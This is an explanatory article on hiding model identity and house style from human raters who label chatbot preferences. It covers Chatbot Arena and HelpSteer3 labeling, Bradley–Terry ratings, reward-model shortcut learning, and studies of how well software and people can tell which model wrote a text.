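# Blinding human annotators to model identity and house style during preference labeling

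## How preference labels are collected and what blinding hides

A preference label records a human rater's judgment that one of two chatbot responses to the same question is better, or that the two are equal. Public leaderboards use these labels to rank chatbots, and developers use them to train new ones through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Blinding means withholding from raters any information about which model wrote a response, for much the same reason that drug trials hide who got the placebo. Text is harder to blind than a pill because raters have to read a response to judge it, and each company's models tend to have a house style, a set of habits in wording, tone, length and formatting.

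### One label from start to finish

HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, is a well-documented case of paid labeling (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The team took prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations and had two different models, from a pool of 17, answer each one. Three to five annotators independently scored each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a draw, and wrote a sentence or two to justify the choice. The team dropped every pair that any annotator had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining pair, it kept the three scores closest to one another, discarded the pair if those scores lay more than two points apart, and rounded their average to a whole number. Pairs that averaged out to zero stayed in the published data but not in the training set. The result was 40,476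 labeled pairs from a workforce of more than 6,400 people.

Filtering labels by annotator agreement removes careless and eccentric judgments but not biases that annotators share. If three annotators all like the same house style, or all recognize a model from a company they trust, their scores agree and the label passes the filter.

Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, which scores responses. Wang, Zeng and colleagues started from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, added a layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of a response into one number, and trained it to give preferred responses higher numbers. In a further round of training, the reward model scored a chatbot's responses, and the chatbot shifted toward those that scored well. Its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. The annotators' choices therefore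 had a large effect on a chatbot that none of them had rated.

### A battle on Chatbot Arena

Volunteers are the other large source of labels. Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research organization LMSYS opened in 2023, is now a company called Arena. In each "battle", a visitor types any prompt and the site shows answers from two models side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. As of November 22, Arena (2026) had counted 9,241,799 votes on 427 models in its text ranking. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company also passes some of the feedback to developers, who use it to improve their models.

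*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the founders asked for comparisons instead of scores because a large crowd is hard to hold to one grading rubric. Later data support the choice. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, so voters were getting harder to satisfy. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Comparisons are therefore steadier than absolute verdicts, but that doesn't show they are fair, because a constant bias toward one company's style would also produce no trend.

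### From votes to ratings

To turn votes into a ranking, Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each chatbot one strength score b. The probability that model i beats model j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j)))

Suppose model A wins 600 of 1,000 battles against model B. The odds are 600 to 400, or 1.5, so the difference in their scores is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.405. If B has the same advantage over a third model C, then A's lead over C is 0.811, and the formula predicts that A will win 69% of their battles, even if the two have never been compared directly. With many models, the scores generally can't match every pair's results exactly, so the computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Since only differences between scores matter, someone has to fix one score arbitrarily.

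LMSYS began with the online version of Elo, the rating system of chess, which updates a player's rating after each game and so gives recent games more weight. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post from December of that year, the team explained why it had switched: chess players improve, whereas most chatbots stay fixed once released, and the site has the full history of battles to hand. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The published ratings still look like chess ratings, because Arena multiplies the scores by 400 and adds 1,000, a step it calls purely cosmetic. That multiplier is exact for scores expressed in powers of ten. For b as defined above, the conversion is

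rating = 1,000 + (400 / ln 10) × b ≈ 1,000 + 173.7 × b

A's lead of 0.405 over B therefore comes to about 70 points, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

The gaps are far smaller at the top of the table. In the November 22 ranking, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,527 and its sibling Gemini 4 Argon scored 1,520. A seven-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate of 51%, which very little bias can produce. Suppose two models are equally good, but 2 voters in 100 always pick one of them because they know whose it is, while the other 98 split evenly. The favored model then wins 51% of the battles. The rating formula doesn't account for voters' reasons, so if the same thing happens against all opponents of its own strength, the model gains about seven points.

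### Hiding the name and hiding the style

Arena's interface hides the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, this is meant to ensure fairness and remove potential bias, and only votes cast before the names are revealed count toward the ranking. Some unreleased models appear under code names, so a voter may not learn who developed them even after the reveal.

Hiding a model's name does not hide its house style. A voter who has spent months with one company's chatbot may recognize how it opens an answer, its fondness for bullet points or its habit of ending with an offer of more help. Anything in a response or its presentation that reveals the model behind it is an identity leak, and style remains a leak even when the interface works as intended. Revealing the models' names after each vote may help regular voters learn these styles, since it shows them which model wrote each response. Chen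 and colleagues write that blind voting stops people from judging a model by its reputation, which is true for voters who cannot tell the models apart by their prose.

Hiding a model's name from raters leaves the response unchanged, but hiding its house style means changing the text they are supposed to judge. Some elements of style, such as a clear layout or a sensible length, are part of what makes an answer useful.

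### Three effects that look alike

Knowledge or style can tilt a label in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

A rater who believes a response came from a company she trusts may sincerely find it more convincing than the same words from an unknown source. Distrust can have the opposite effect, and both biases can occur even when she is wrong about which model wrote the response.

In vote steering, a rater identifies the model behind an anonymous response and deliberately votes for or against it regardless of quality, perhaps out of loyalty or for money.

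A rater may also like a style without knowing which model it belongs to. Hiding the model's name has no effect on this preference, because the preference doesn't depend on the name. Whether it counts as a bias depends on how the label is used. A leaderboard of what people enjoy reading should arguably include it, but a ranking of accuracy should not.

A small extension of the way Chen and colleagues describe a vote makes the difference more exact. In their account a voter perceives some quality q in each answer, rejects both if neither reaches a personal threshold, and otherwise picks the higher. Now let s stand for the pleasure a rater takes in the manner of a response, and k for whatever a belief about its author adds or subtracts. When the vote is decisive, a sincere rater chooses A if

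q_A + s_A + k_A > q_B + s_B + k_B

Hiding the model's name is meant to make k zero, but this works only if the rater forms no belief from the text about which model wrote it. Hiding the name does not change s. The inequality also does not describe a rater who steers votes, because that rater needs only to know which side the target is on.

A preference label records little about why an annotator chose a response. In an invented example, someone asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the refrigerator. A model called Alder praises the question, puts "about one week" in bold, adds two bullet points saying that the same goes for peeled eggs and that eggs left at room temperature for more than two hours should be thrown out, and offers tips on peeling. A model called Birch gives the same three facts in two plain sentences. Maria recognizes Alder, which she has found reliable at work, and trusts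 its answer more. Tom also recognizes Alder, wants it at the top of the leaderboard, and votes for it without reading Birch's answer. Ines has never heard of either model but likes bullet points. All three choose Alder, so their labels are identical.

The usual records would not distinguish Maria from Tom. The public Arena log that Chen and colleagues used covers about 1.8 million battles. For each, it gives the two models, the vote, a scrambled voter identifier, the time, the language, the number of turns, the lengths of the texts and some tags describing the prompt. It has no field for what the voter believed about the source. The written justifications in HelpSteer3-Preference come closer to recording this, but Maria would probably write that the answer seemed reliable, and Tom would be unlikely to admit what he had done.

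### What a reward model can learn from such labels

A leaderboard needs one score per model. A reward model has to score each response, including responses from models that did not exist when the raters did their work, so it can only go by the text. Its training commonly uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, with the reward r of each response in place of the strength b of each model:

P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_1 − r_2)))

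Any feature of the text that helps predict the label will improve the fit, whether or not it is related to quality. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which *DynaCF* (2026) defines as reliance on correlations that predict well in the training data but do not match the intended task.

How strong can such a shortcut be? Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked it out for data in which every pair comes from the same two models and one of them always supplies the preferred response. Take some stylistic feature, such as the use of bullet points, that appears in a share p_c of the preferred model's responses and a share p_r of the other's. A rule that looks at nothing but this feature, and guesses when it finds no difference, predicts the label with accuracy

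1/2 + 1/2 × |p_c − p_r|

If Alder uses bullets in 80% of its responses and Birch in 30%, an annotator who attributes every response with bullets to Alder and every other response to Birch will be right 75% of the time, given equal numbers of responses from each model. Collecting more data will not remove this clue to model identity, because the models consistently differ in how often they use bullets.

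Human votes are never this one-sided, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose Alder wins a share w of its battles with Birch, and that within those battles the votes don't depend on bullets. The rule's accuracy is then 1/2 + 1/2 × (p_c − p_r) × (2w − 1). If the responses are equally good and Alder wins 60% of the battles entirely because of its reputation, the accuracy is 55%. No rater in this example cares about bullet points, but they still help predict the votes, so the reward model can learn to reward them. It then scores formatting higher because of Maria's trust and Tom's loyalty, and it will do so for any model that writes the same way.

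Drawing responses from many models weakens the shortcut, because a given habit then appears in the winning response in some pairs and in the losing response in others. Curci and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A small open model gained 4.8 points on average across four benchmarks when it trained on pairs from a varied pool, and lost 0.14 when the pairs came from just two models. An automated judge ranked the varied data, while model size decided the labels in the two-model pairs, so the difference can't be attributed to diversity alone, although adding more models without a judge also helped in most cases. Pooling cancels only habits that are unrelated to winning. If raters favor one company wherever they recognize it, its habits will still appear mostly in winning responses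 throughout the pool.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, got their safest models from a single source. This is consistent with the point above because both responses in each pair came from the model being trained, leaving little difference in house style to exploit. When GPT-4o supplied the preferred responses and the trained model the rejected ones, a simple classifier could easily tell the two groups apart. The training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and the resulting models were much easier to prompt into giving harmful answers, though their scores on general tasks hardly differed.

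Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained two reward models from the same starting point, one on their English-language preference labels and one on their multilingual labels, and tested both on pairs with a known right answer. The English model chose the correct response 84.6% of the time when both responses were concise, but only 59.8% when the wrong one was wordy. The multilingual model's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. The two sets of labels differed in tasks and contractor as well as language, so the cause of the difference is unclear, but the sensitivity to length evidently came from the labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also traces the biases of reward models to surface features that are unevenly spread between preferred and rejected responses in the training data, and warns that standard training magnifies them.

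There is weaker evidence that reward models respond to the style of particular sources, and not just to length or bullets in general. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that resemblance to a given model's style accounts for about 1% of the variance in how reward models rank responses on average, and for 4–16% with some individual models. The paper suggests that datasets in which a few model families are heavily represented, such as Chatbot Arena's, may be responsible, but a correlation cannot show that raters' votes caused the effect. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models trained on preference data from Tulu, an open model family, ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on other data did. It also found that reward models favored the output of the model they were built from, regardless of the labels, so even perfect blinding of raters would not remove that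 bias.

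## What in a response reveals which model wrote it

A rater who cannot see a model's name can still look for clues to its identity in the response. To measure how identifiable responses are, researchers have software guess which model wrote them, and the best programs are almost never wrong about text from the largest companies' models. These results show that the text contains identifying information, but not whether human raters notice it, since a program can use patterns that no reader would see.

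### Cues, from the plainest to the faintest

The clearest cue is a response in which the model states its own name. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) tested a commercial service that claimed to run Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but the model identified itself as Google's Gemma 4, and the service's billing records also matched Gemma 4. Refusals can be almost as clear a cue if a company's models decline requests in a stock phrase.

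Annotators can see a response's formatting before they read it. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared five chatbots from 2024. ChatGPT tended to use headers and bold the key points in its numbered lists, whereas many of Claude's answers had no headers or bold text.

Differences in punctuation are harder to notice. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to identify the source of a text and explain their answers. The explanations linked curly quotation marks and a missing comma before the last "and" of a list to OpenAI's GPT models, a mix of curly and straight quotation marks to Google's Gemini, and spaces around dashes to Anthropic's Claude.

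Each model also uses some words more often than other models do. In Sun and colleagues' data, "certainly", "such as" and "overall" pointed to ChatGPT, while "according to" and "based on" pointed to Claude. A regular user might notice an answer that opens with "Certainly!", but would hardly notice that Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the other chatbots did.

Structure is harder to see because it is spread across the whole response. An AI judge that compared pairs of answers for the same team described ChatGPT as opening with context and Claude as starting with the point.

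The choice of content is an even weaker clue to which model wrote a response. When Desai and colleagues had models write news articles, Gemini invented named sources and quotations, while GPT pointed out gaps in the evidence and left them unfilled. A single invented source helps identify the model only if the reader knows that one company's models invent sources more often than others.

### How a classifier turns cues into a guess

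A text classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort new texts into categories, in this case by the model that wrote them. Parikh built a very simple one, which works by counting. He gave 94 models 96 requests such as "Name a smell" and "Name a villain", told them to reply with one word, and repeated each request about eight times. The tally of a model's answers is its profile. To identify an unknown model, the program takes its answers and computes a score for each candidate m:

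score(m) = Σ log [ (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 × V) ]

The sum runs over the unknown model's answers. For each answer, n is the number of times candidate m gave that answer to the same question in its profile, N is the number of answers in the profile for that question, and V is one more than the number of different answers to that question across all models. The method picks the candidate with the highest score. Without the added 0.1, a single answer that a candidate had never given would rule it out.

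Alder and Birch, the two invented models from earlier, each have six recorded answers per question, and V is 20. Alder has answered "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, five times out of six, and Birch never has. If an unknown model answers "petrichor", that answer has probability 5.1/8 under Alder's profile and 0.1/8 under Birch's, so it favors Alder by 51 to 1. If its answer to the next question is one that Alder has given once and Birch five times, Alder's lead shrinks to 11 to 1. Multiplying the ratios in this way combines the weak evidence from each answer.

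With one answer to each of five questions, the program picked the right model out of 94 in 28.1% of trials, compared with about 1% for guessing. Ten answers raised this to 54.5% and forty to 92.5%. The program ignored capital letters and merged spelling variants, so it identified models almost entirely by word choice rather than formatting. A model's occasional odd answers also helped identify it. With forty answers, a version that considered only each model's favorite answers scored 76%, while the full method scored 92% on the same questions.

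A one-line system prompt, a hidden instruction a company can place before a user's message, lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points. Ordinary ratings don't supply forty answers to known questions, but Arena's visitors write their own prompts, so someone trying to steer votes could choose questions that distinguish models.

### Which features carry the signal

A classifier for ordinary responses has to learn from whatever is in the text, because it can't rely on fixed questions. A basic version counts every word and pair of words, gives more weight to those that appear in few responses, and learns how strongly each one points to each model. It then adds up the evidence in a new response and picks the model with the highest total. Sun and colleagues used this method to distinguish five chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), and it was right 85.5% of the time.

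The team's main classifier was a neural network already trained to represent text as numbers. The team trained it further on 10,000 responses from each chatbot and tested it on 1,000 new ones from each. It identified the correct chatbot 97.1% of the time, and at least 97.2% of the time when choosing between only two. To find out which features it used, the team removed parts of the responses and trained it again on what was left.

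| What is left of the response | Accuracy (guessing gives 20%) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 97.1% |
| Words in order, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting marks, with the other text masked | 73.1% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |

Vocabulary reveals more about which model wrote a response than any other single feature. Formatting alone also reveals a lot, but the words carry most of the same information, so removing formatting and punctuation lowers the classifier's accuracy by only two points. In a separate test with four open models, telling them to answer in plain text lowered accuracy modestly, from 96.3% to 91.4%, and limiting them to one paragraph and 100 words lowered it to 93.0%. Paraphrasing weakens the cues but doesn't remove them.

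The trace comes more from the model itself than from the settings used to run it. The network could barely distinguish responses that one model had produced under different sampling settings, which control how randomly it picks each word. Its best result was 59.6%, where guessing gives 50%. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that randomness in training can make models distinguishable even when they are trained on identical data.

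Wording also identifies newer models better than length and formatting do. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested one model from each of eight families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. A classifier that used only words and short strings of characters identified the model 80.1% of the time, against 52.4% for one that used only length, layout, punctuation and repetition. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The researchers then cut words from both ends of each response and removed all formatting, capitals and punctuation. The word-based classifier still scored 67.8%, but the other fell to 25.6%.

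Combining all feature types gave 81.4% accuracy, well below the 97.1% for the 2024 chatbots. But Modarres and colleagues used a simpler classifier, which had to choose among more models and was trained on about 640 responses per model instead of 10,000, so the lower figure doesn't mean that models have grown more alike.

How easily a response can be traced to its model depends heavily on the task. In one set of prompts, their classifier identified the model behind 95.3% of arguments and pieces of advice and 84.7% of explanations, but only 35.9% of rewritten texts and 39.4% of texts that combined material from given sources. When the prompt supplies most of the content, the model determines less of the response, which leaves fewer clues to its identity. Blinding should therefore be easier for editing tasks than for open questions, at least when a program is trying to identify the model.

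Longer texts are also easier to attribute. After paraphrasing the responses and removing their formatting and punctuation, the team gave the classifier only 50 words at a time. It identified the source model about 22% of the time from words at the beginning or middle and 27% from words at the end, compared with about 50% from a whole response. How a model ends an answer is therefore a useful clue, even after another model has reworded the text.

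### Naming the company without a list of candidates

These classifiers choose from a short list of models and learn from hundreds or thousands of labeled examples of each. A rater usually has no such list and may have only a general impression of how a few chatbots write. In a test somewhat closer to the rater's situation, Desai and colleagues gave a general-purpose AI model one text and asked it to name the developer, family and version of the model that wrote it. The AI model had no list of candidates, sample texts, web access or special training.

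The texts came from 34 models that 11 labs released between September 2024 and October 2026. Each model wrote 25 short stories, 25 news articles and 25 op-eds, apart from a few refusals, for a total of 2,542 texts. Five AI models acted as detectors. The table shows how often each one identified the right lab and how often it identified the exact model.

| Detector | Lab: texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Lab: texts from the other eight | Lab: all texts | Exact model |
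|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |

The scores near 98% are the share of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google that the stronger detectors attributed to the right lab. The detectors were much less reliable when judged by how often a lab they named was correct. Opus 5.5 named Anthropic for 689 texts and was right about only 41.5% of them, because it also attributed many texts from smaller labs to Claude. Its answers of "OpenAI" were right 33.1% of the time. Fable 5.2 did better, at 51% for Anthropic and 39% for OpenAI. These figures depend on the mix of models, and 21 of the 34 models came from the other eight labs. On a leaderboard with a similar mix,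 a confident guess that a response came from Claude could easily be wrong.

Detectors rarely identified recent versions. Opus 5.5 got the version right for about half of the texts by the three oldest models, which date from before the middle of 2025, but never for a text by any of the 24 models that came out in 2026. Of the 1,792 texts by those 24 models, Fable 5.2 matched just one to the correct version. The detectors usually named an older model from the same lab instead, so a house style evidently carries over from one release to the next. Opus 5.5 also recognized the labs behind two models released after it. It was as good at recognizing the three big labs in op-eds in seven other languages, including Hindi and Japanese, where it was right 98.2% of the time.

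The team pooled the reasons detectors gave for their answers into a style profile of each lab. It kept only traits that a detector cited often for one lab and much less often for the others. The table below draws on the profiles from Opus 5.5 and Argon.

| | Stories | News articles | Op-eds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Aphorisms, sparse dialogue, one-line paragraphs | Hedged claims, open admission of gaps in the evidence, few specifics | Aphorisms, balanced contrasts |
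| Claude | Recurring motifs, quiet endings that refer back to the opening, clauses strung together with "and" | Reactions from several sides, polished quotations, spaces around dashes | Accurate real-world detail, an opposing point granted before the reply |
| Gemini | Stacked adjectives, dense sensory detail, mixed quotation marks | Common stock names for invented people, place and date at the top, dramatic adjectives | Clichés, intensifiers |

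A detector's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but there is independent evidence that the labs' styles differ. When the team compared models by their use of 150 common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting, every GPT, Claude and Gemini model was most similar to another model from its own lab in all three kinds of text.

The larger uncertainty is whether the profiles apply to the responses that raters see. The median story was about 2,000 words long, the median news article was about 870, and none of the texts was a chat reply. Length alone may not matter much, since Opus 5.5 correctly named the lab for all 29 texts under 500 words from the big three, but that is a small sample. A chatbot's explanation of how to boil an egg has little room for recurring motifs, though bullet points may reveal which model wrote it.

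### When one model writes like another

Many of the detectors' errors probably come from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of the texts from Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those from Kimi K2.6 to the Chinese company Moonshot, but none of those from their successor, Kimi K3. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed at least 89% of K3's texts to Claude. Desai and colleagues cite a joint advisory in which US agencies report that Moonshot trained K3 on data from an earlier Claude model. The detectors also mistook most texts from the newest models of Alibaba, MiniMax and xAI for GPT's.

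Another possible explanation is that detectors sometimes name a famous model when faced with an unfamiliar one. Opus 5.5 and Argon also attributed most texts from the older Kimi K2 to Claude, but pointed to few of Claude's typical traits in them. They found many more in K3's texts, including the same dry wit. Word and punctuation counts support the view that style matters. The more a model's counts resembled Claude's rather than GPT's, the more often detectors attributed its texts to Claude (rank correlation 0.85). This is still indirect evidence of distillation, because recent models from several labs share a dense style, which accounts for part of the resemblance.

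Experiments show that training data can pass on a style. Sun and colleagues trained two different base models, from Meta and Google, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they instead trained copies of a single base model on responses from two different models, a classifier could tell the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy.

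Distilled models seldom imitate the original perfectly, though. Modarres and colleagues compared three distilled models with the models they had learned from. A classifier given labeled examples of both told them apart 74.6%, 77.9% and 99.6% of the time. Distillation is therefore more likely to mislead someone who knows the original's style but has never knowingly read the copy's output.

A rater who trusts Claude and recognizes its manner in a response from Kimi K3 could favor the response for that reason, and Moonshot would benefit from Anthropic's reputation.

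## How often human raters recognize a model

A model's reputation can only sway a rater who has some idea which model wrote the response. No published study seems to have measured the recognition rate during real preference labeling, either on Arena or among paid annotators. Most research concerns a related task, telling AI text from human text. Some heavy users of chatbots do this almost perfectly, while most other people do little better than chance. The sparse evidence on telling one model from another suggests that people who know the models well do better than chance but much worse than software.

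### Telling AI text from human text

The best human results come from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, in which Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested nine freelancers. The team took 30 articles of under 1,000 words from American newspapers and magazines and had GPT-4o write a counterpart to each, with the same title and a similar length. The freelancers read all 60 in random order, without knowing that the articles came in pairs. They judged whether a person or an AI had written each one, rated their confidence and explained their reasons in a paragraph.

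Four of the nine raters didn't use chatbots, or didn't use them for writing. They labeled 56.7% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they were practically guessing. The other five often wrote or edited with chatbots. These experts caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged only 3.3% of the human ones, although they received no training or feedback. Average confidence was similar in the two groups, at 4.03 out of 5 for the nonexperts and 4.39 for the experts. A rater's confidence is therefore weak evidence that they have correctly recognized AI writing.

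The experts then judged four more batches of 60 articles, with AI articles from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with a round of paraphrasing, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-pro, and o1-pro with instructions to avoid the habits the experts had described. Across all five batches, the majority vote of the five experts was wrong about only one of 300 articles. Individual experts were less consistent in the share of AI articles they caught.

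| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, avoiding known habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 96.7% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| Expert 2 | 96.7% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Expert 3 | 86.7% | 100% | 93.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Expert 4 | 90.0% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Expert 5 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

Expert 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, but o1-pro used plenty of both, so experience with older models can evidently mislead a reader about a new one. The sample was also small. The team found one freelancer who scored almost perfectly, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, who did about as well. This supports the link between experience and accuracy, but it doesn't show how common such readers are among the people who label preferences.

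Larger groups of ordinary readers do much worse. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of news texts and could not reliably distinguish human writing from the output of six models, including small open ones. Participants in *When ELIZA meets therapists* correctly attributed 51.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 56.1% of therapists' responses. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers classified research abstracts as human, AI, or human with AI edits. They did no better than chance and attributed only about 10% of the abstracts entirely to AI.

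Raters do better in some studies. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 recent studies of text, images and voices and found that accuracy varied widely. The reasons are hard to isolate because the studies differ in almost everything, including genre, participants, language and AI model (*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*).

Experience is probably the largest factor. The evidence includes the contrast between Russell and colleagues' two groups and results from an online Turing test, a game in which players chat with a hidden partner and decide whether it is human. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that players who knew more about language models were better at detecting AI, as were those who had played more games. Practice may have helped, but better players may also have chosen to play more. Expertise in the subject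 of a text is a poor substitute for experience with chatbots. The clinicians in *Confidence without consensus?* correctly identified 62.4% of human-written urology abstracts but only 49.3% of AI-written ones.

The type of text also matters. Scientific abstracts follow strict conventions, which leave an author little room for personal habits. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, participants correctly classified 60% of general-interest texts and 54% of scientific ones, but they picked out the human social media comment 78% of the time. Accuracy reached 83.1% in *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*. Answers to questions are close to what preference raters read, but much of the readers' success came from spotting the human answers, which a typical preference pair does not contain. They recognized 154 of the specialists'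 160 answers and only 112 of the chatbots' 160.

Instructions to the model can also change how often people recognize it as an AI. In a later Turing test at UC San Diego, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time when it was told to play a persona, and far less often when it was not, according to the university's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Most preference labels are for responses that chatbots wrote in their usual style, which seems to be easier to recognize.

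Evidence is mixed on whether longer texts make a model easier for people to recognize. Programs attribute longer texts more accurately, and *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier research, reports the same of people, but later results are less consistent. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, the odds of a correct judgment fell by 6.1% with each additional word, so ten more words would nearly halve them. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people a real Reddit discussion beside an AI imitation of the same length. Participants picked the real one 61% of the time, and the number of comments had no significant overall effect. Extra text helps only readers who know what to look for and keep reading attentively.

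### What successful detectors notice

The experts in Russell and colleagues' study mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations, including words such as "crucial" and "testament" that chatbots overuse. They mentioned sentence structure in 35.9%, complaining about lists of exactly three items and contrasts of the form "it's not just this, it's this". They mentioned grammar, originality and the sound of quotations in 22% to 25% each. One expert thought the quotations in a GPT-4o article were fake because everyone quoted spoke the same way.

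The nonexperts looked at some of the same features as the experts but drew the wrong conclusions. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the experts knew which words to suspect. The nonexperts also expected people to write more grammatically than chatbots, when the reverse is true. They attributed neutral prose to AI, which led them to flag many human articles as AI-written.

In the Reddit experiment, Bouleimen and colleagues analyzed the comments of the 58 people who had been right at least 80% of the time. Style came up in 82.5% of the comments, content in 49.1% and format in 17.5%. The most common complaint was a lack of sarcasm, irony or humor. Some participants called the AI replies too long, although the team had told the models to match the human word counts. These participants may have been reacting to over-explanation and calling it length. Raters who correctly recognize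 a model may therefore still be wrong about how they recognized it.

### Telling one model from another

Preference raters usually know that both responses came from AI, so to recognize a model they would have to distinguish one AI's writing from another's. Skill at detecting AI text may not carry over to this task, because chatbots share many of the cues. In Russell and colleagues' data, 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included someone named Emily or Sarah, so the names help identify text as AI-written but are almost useless for identifying which model wrote it.

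At least four of the five experts had never used Claude, yet three of these caught 96.7% or more of its articles, so they must have relied largely on habits that Claude shares with ChatGPT. The exception was Expert 2, who depended heavily on vocabulary and didn't know which words Claude overuses. This expert caught 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the same batch, after flagging none of the human articles in the GPT-4o batch. This is weak evidence, from one person, that familiarity with one model's vocabulary doesn't transfer to another's.

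The only direct figure for people telling models apart comes from Sun and colleagues, whose classifier distinguished five chatbots with 97% accuracy. When the researchers tried to do it themselves, with just two models to choose from, they were right only 60% to 70% of the time, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*. To turn such a score into a recognition rate, suppose that a reader recognizes the model in a share k of cases and guesses in the rest, with a chance g of guessing correctly. The accuracy a is then

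a = k + (1 − k) × g, so k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

With two models, g is 0.5, so an accuracy of 60% to 70% implies a recognition rate of 20% to 40%. This is only a rough estimate because readers often have a hunch rather than certain knowledge. The accuracy figure comes from a remark in a university news article about people who were studying these models. Ordinary raters would probably do worse, though someone who talks to one chatbot every day might do better at recognizing it.

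Readers respond to differences between models even when they aren't asked to name the model. Bouleimen and colleagues' participants picked the real Reddit discussion 66% of the time when the imitation came from GPT-4o and 56% when it came from Meta's Llama 3 70B. Among the urology abstracts, clinicians identified 56.8% of GPT's as AI, 50.9% of Gemini's and 40.0% of Claude's. But in the Japanese texts used in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Claude 3.5 was the easiest of seven AI models to detect. How recognizable a model is to people evidently depends on the language, the kind of text and the model version, so a rate from one setting can't be assumed to apply to another.

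A rater can also notice a consistent difference between two sources but mistake each source for the other. In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, three raters compared 18 pairs of step-by-step therapy plans, one by an expert and one by GPT-5, and later guessed which was the AI's. One rater was right about only 1 pair, and the other two were right about 10 and 6. Random guessing would get about 9 right, so the first rater almost certainly saw a real difference but attributed it the wrong way around. A preference rater who always confused two chatbots in this way would have a recognition rate of zero, but could still consistently favor one company's responses while believing they were the other's.

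Raters may come to recognize a model without knowing its name. In *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, reviewers scored answers from GPT, Gemini and Claude to 40 questions. Each model's answers carried the same letter (A, B or C) throughout, so a reviewer who liked the first few answers marked A could give later ones the benefit of the doubt. The researchers acknowledged that style might reveal the models and called their method "model-name blinding". Changing the labels between comparisons prevents raters from tracking a model by its label. The data-labeling company Surge AI randomized labels for each conversation when its evaluators compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.

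### A public blind test of GPT-5 and GPT-4o

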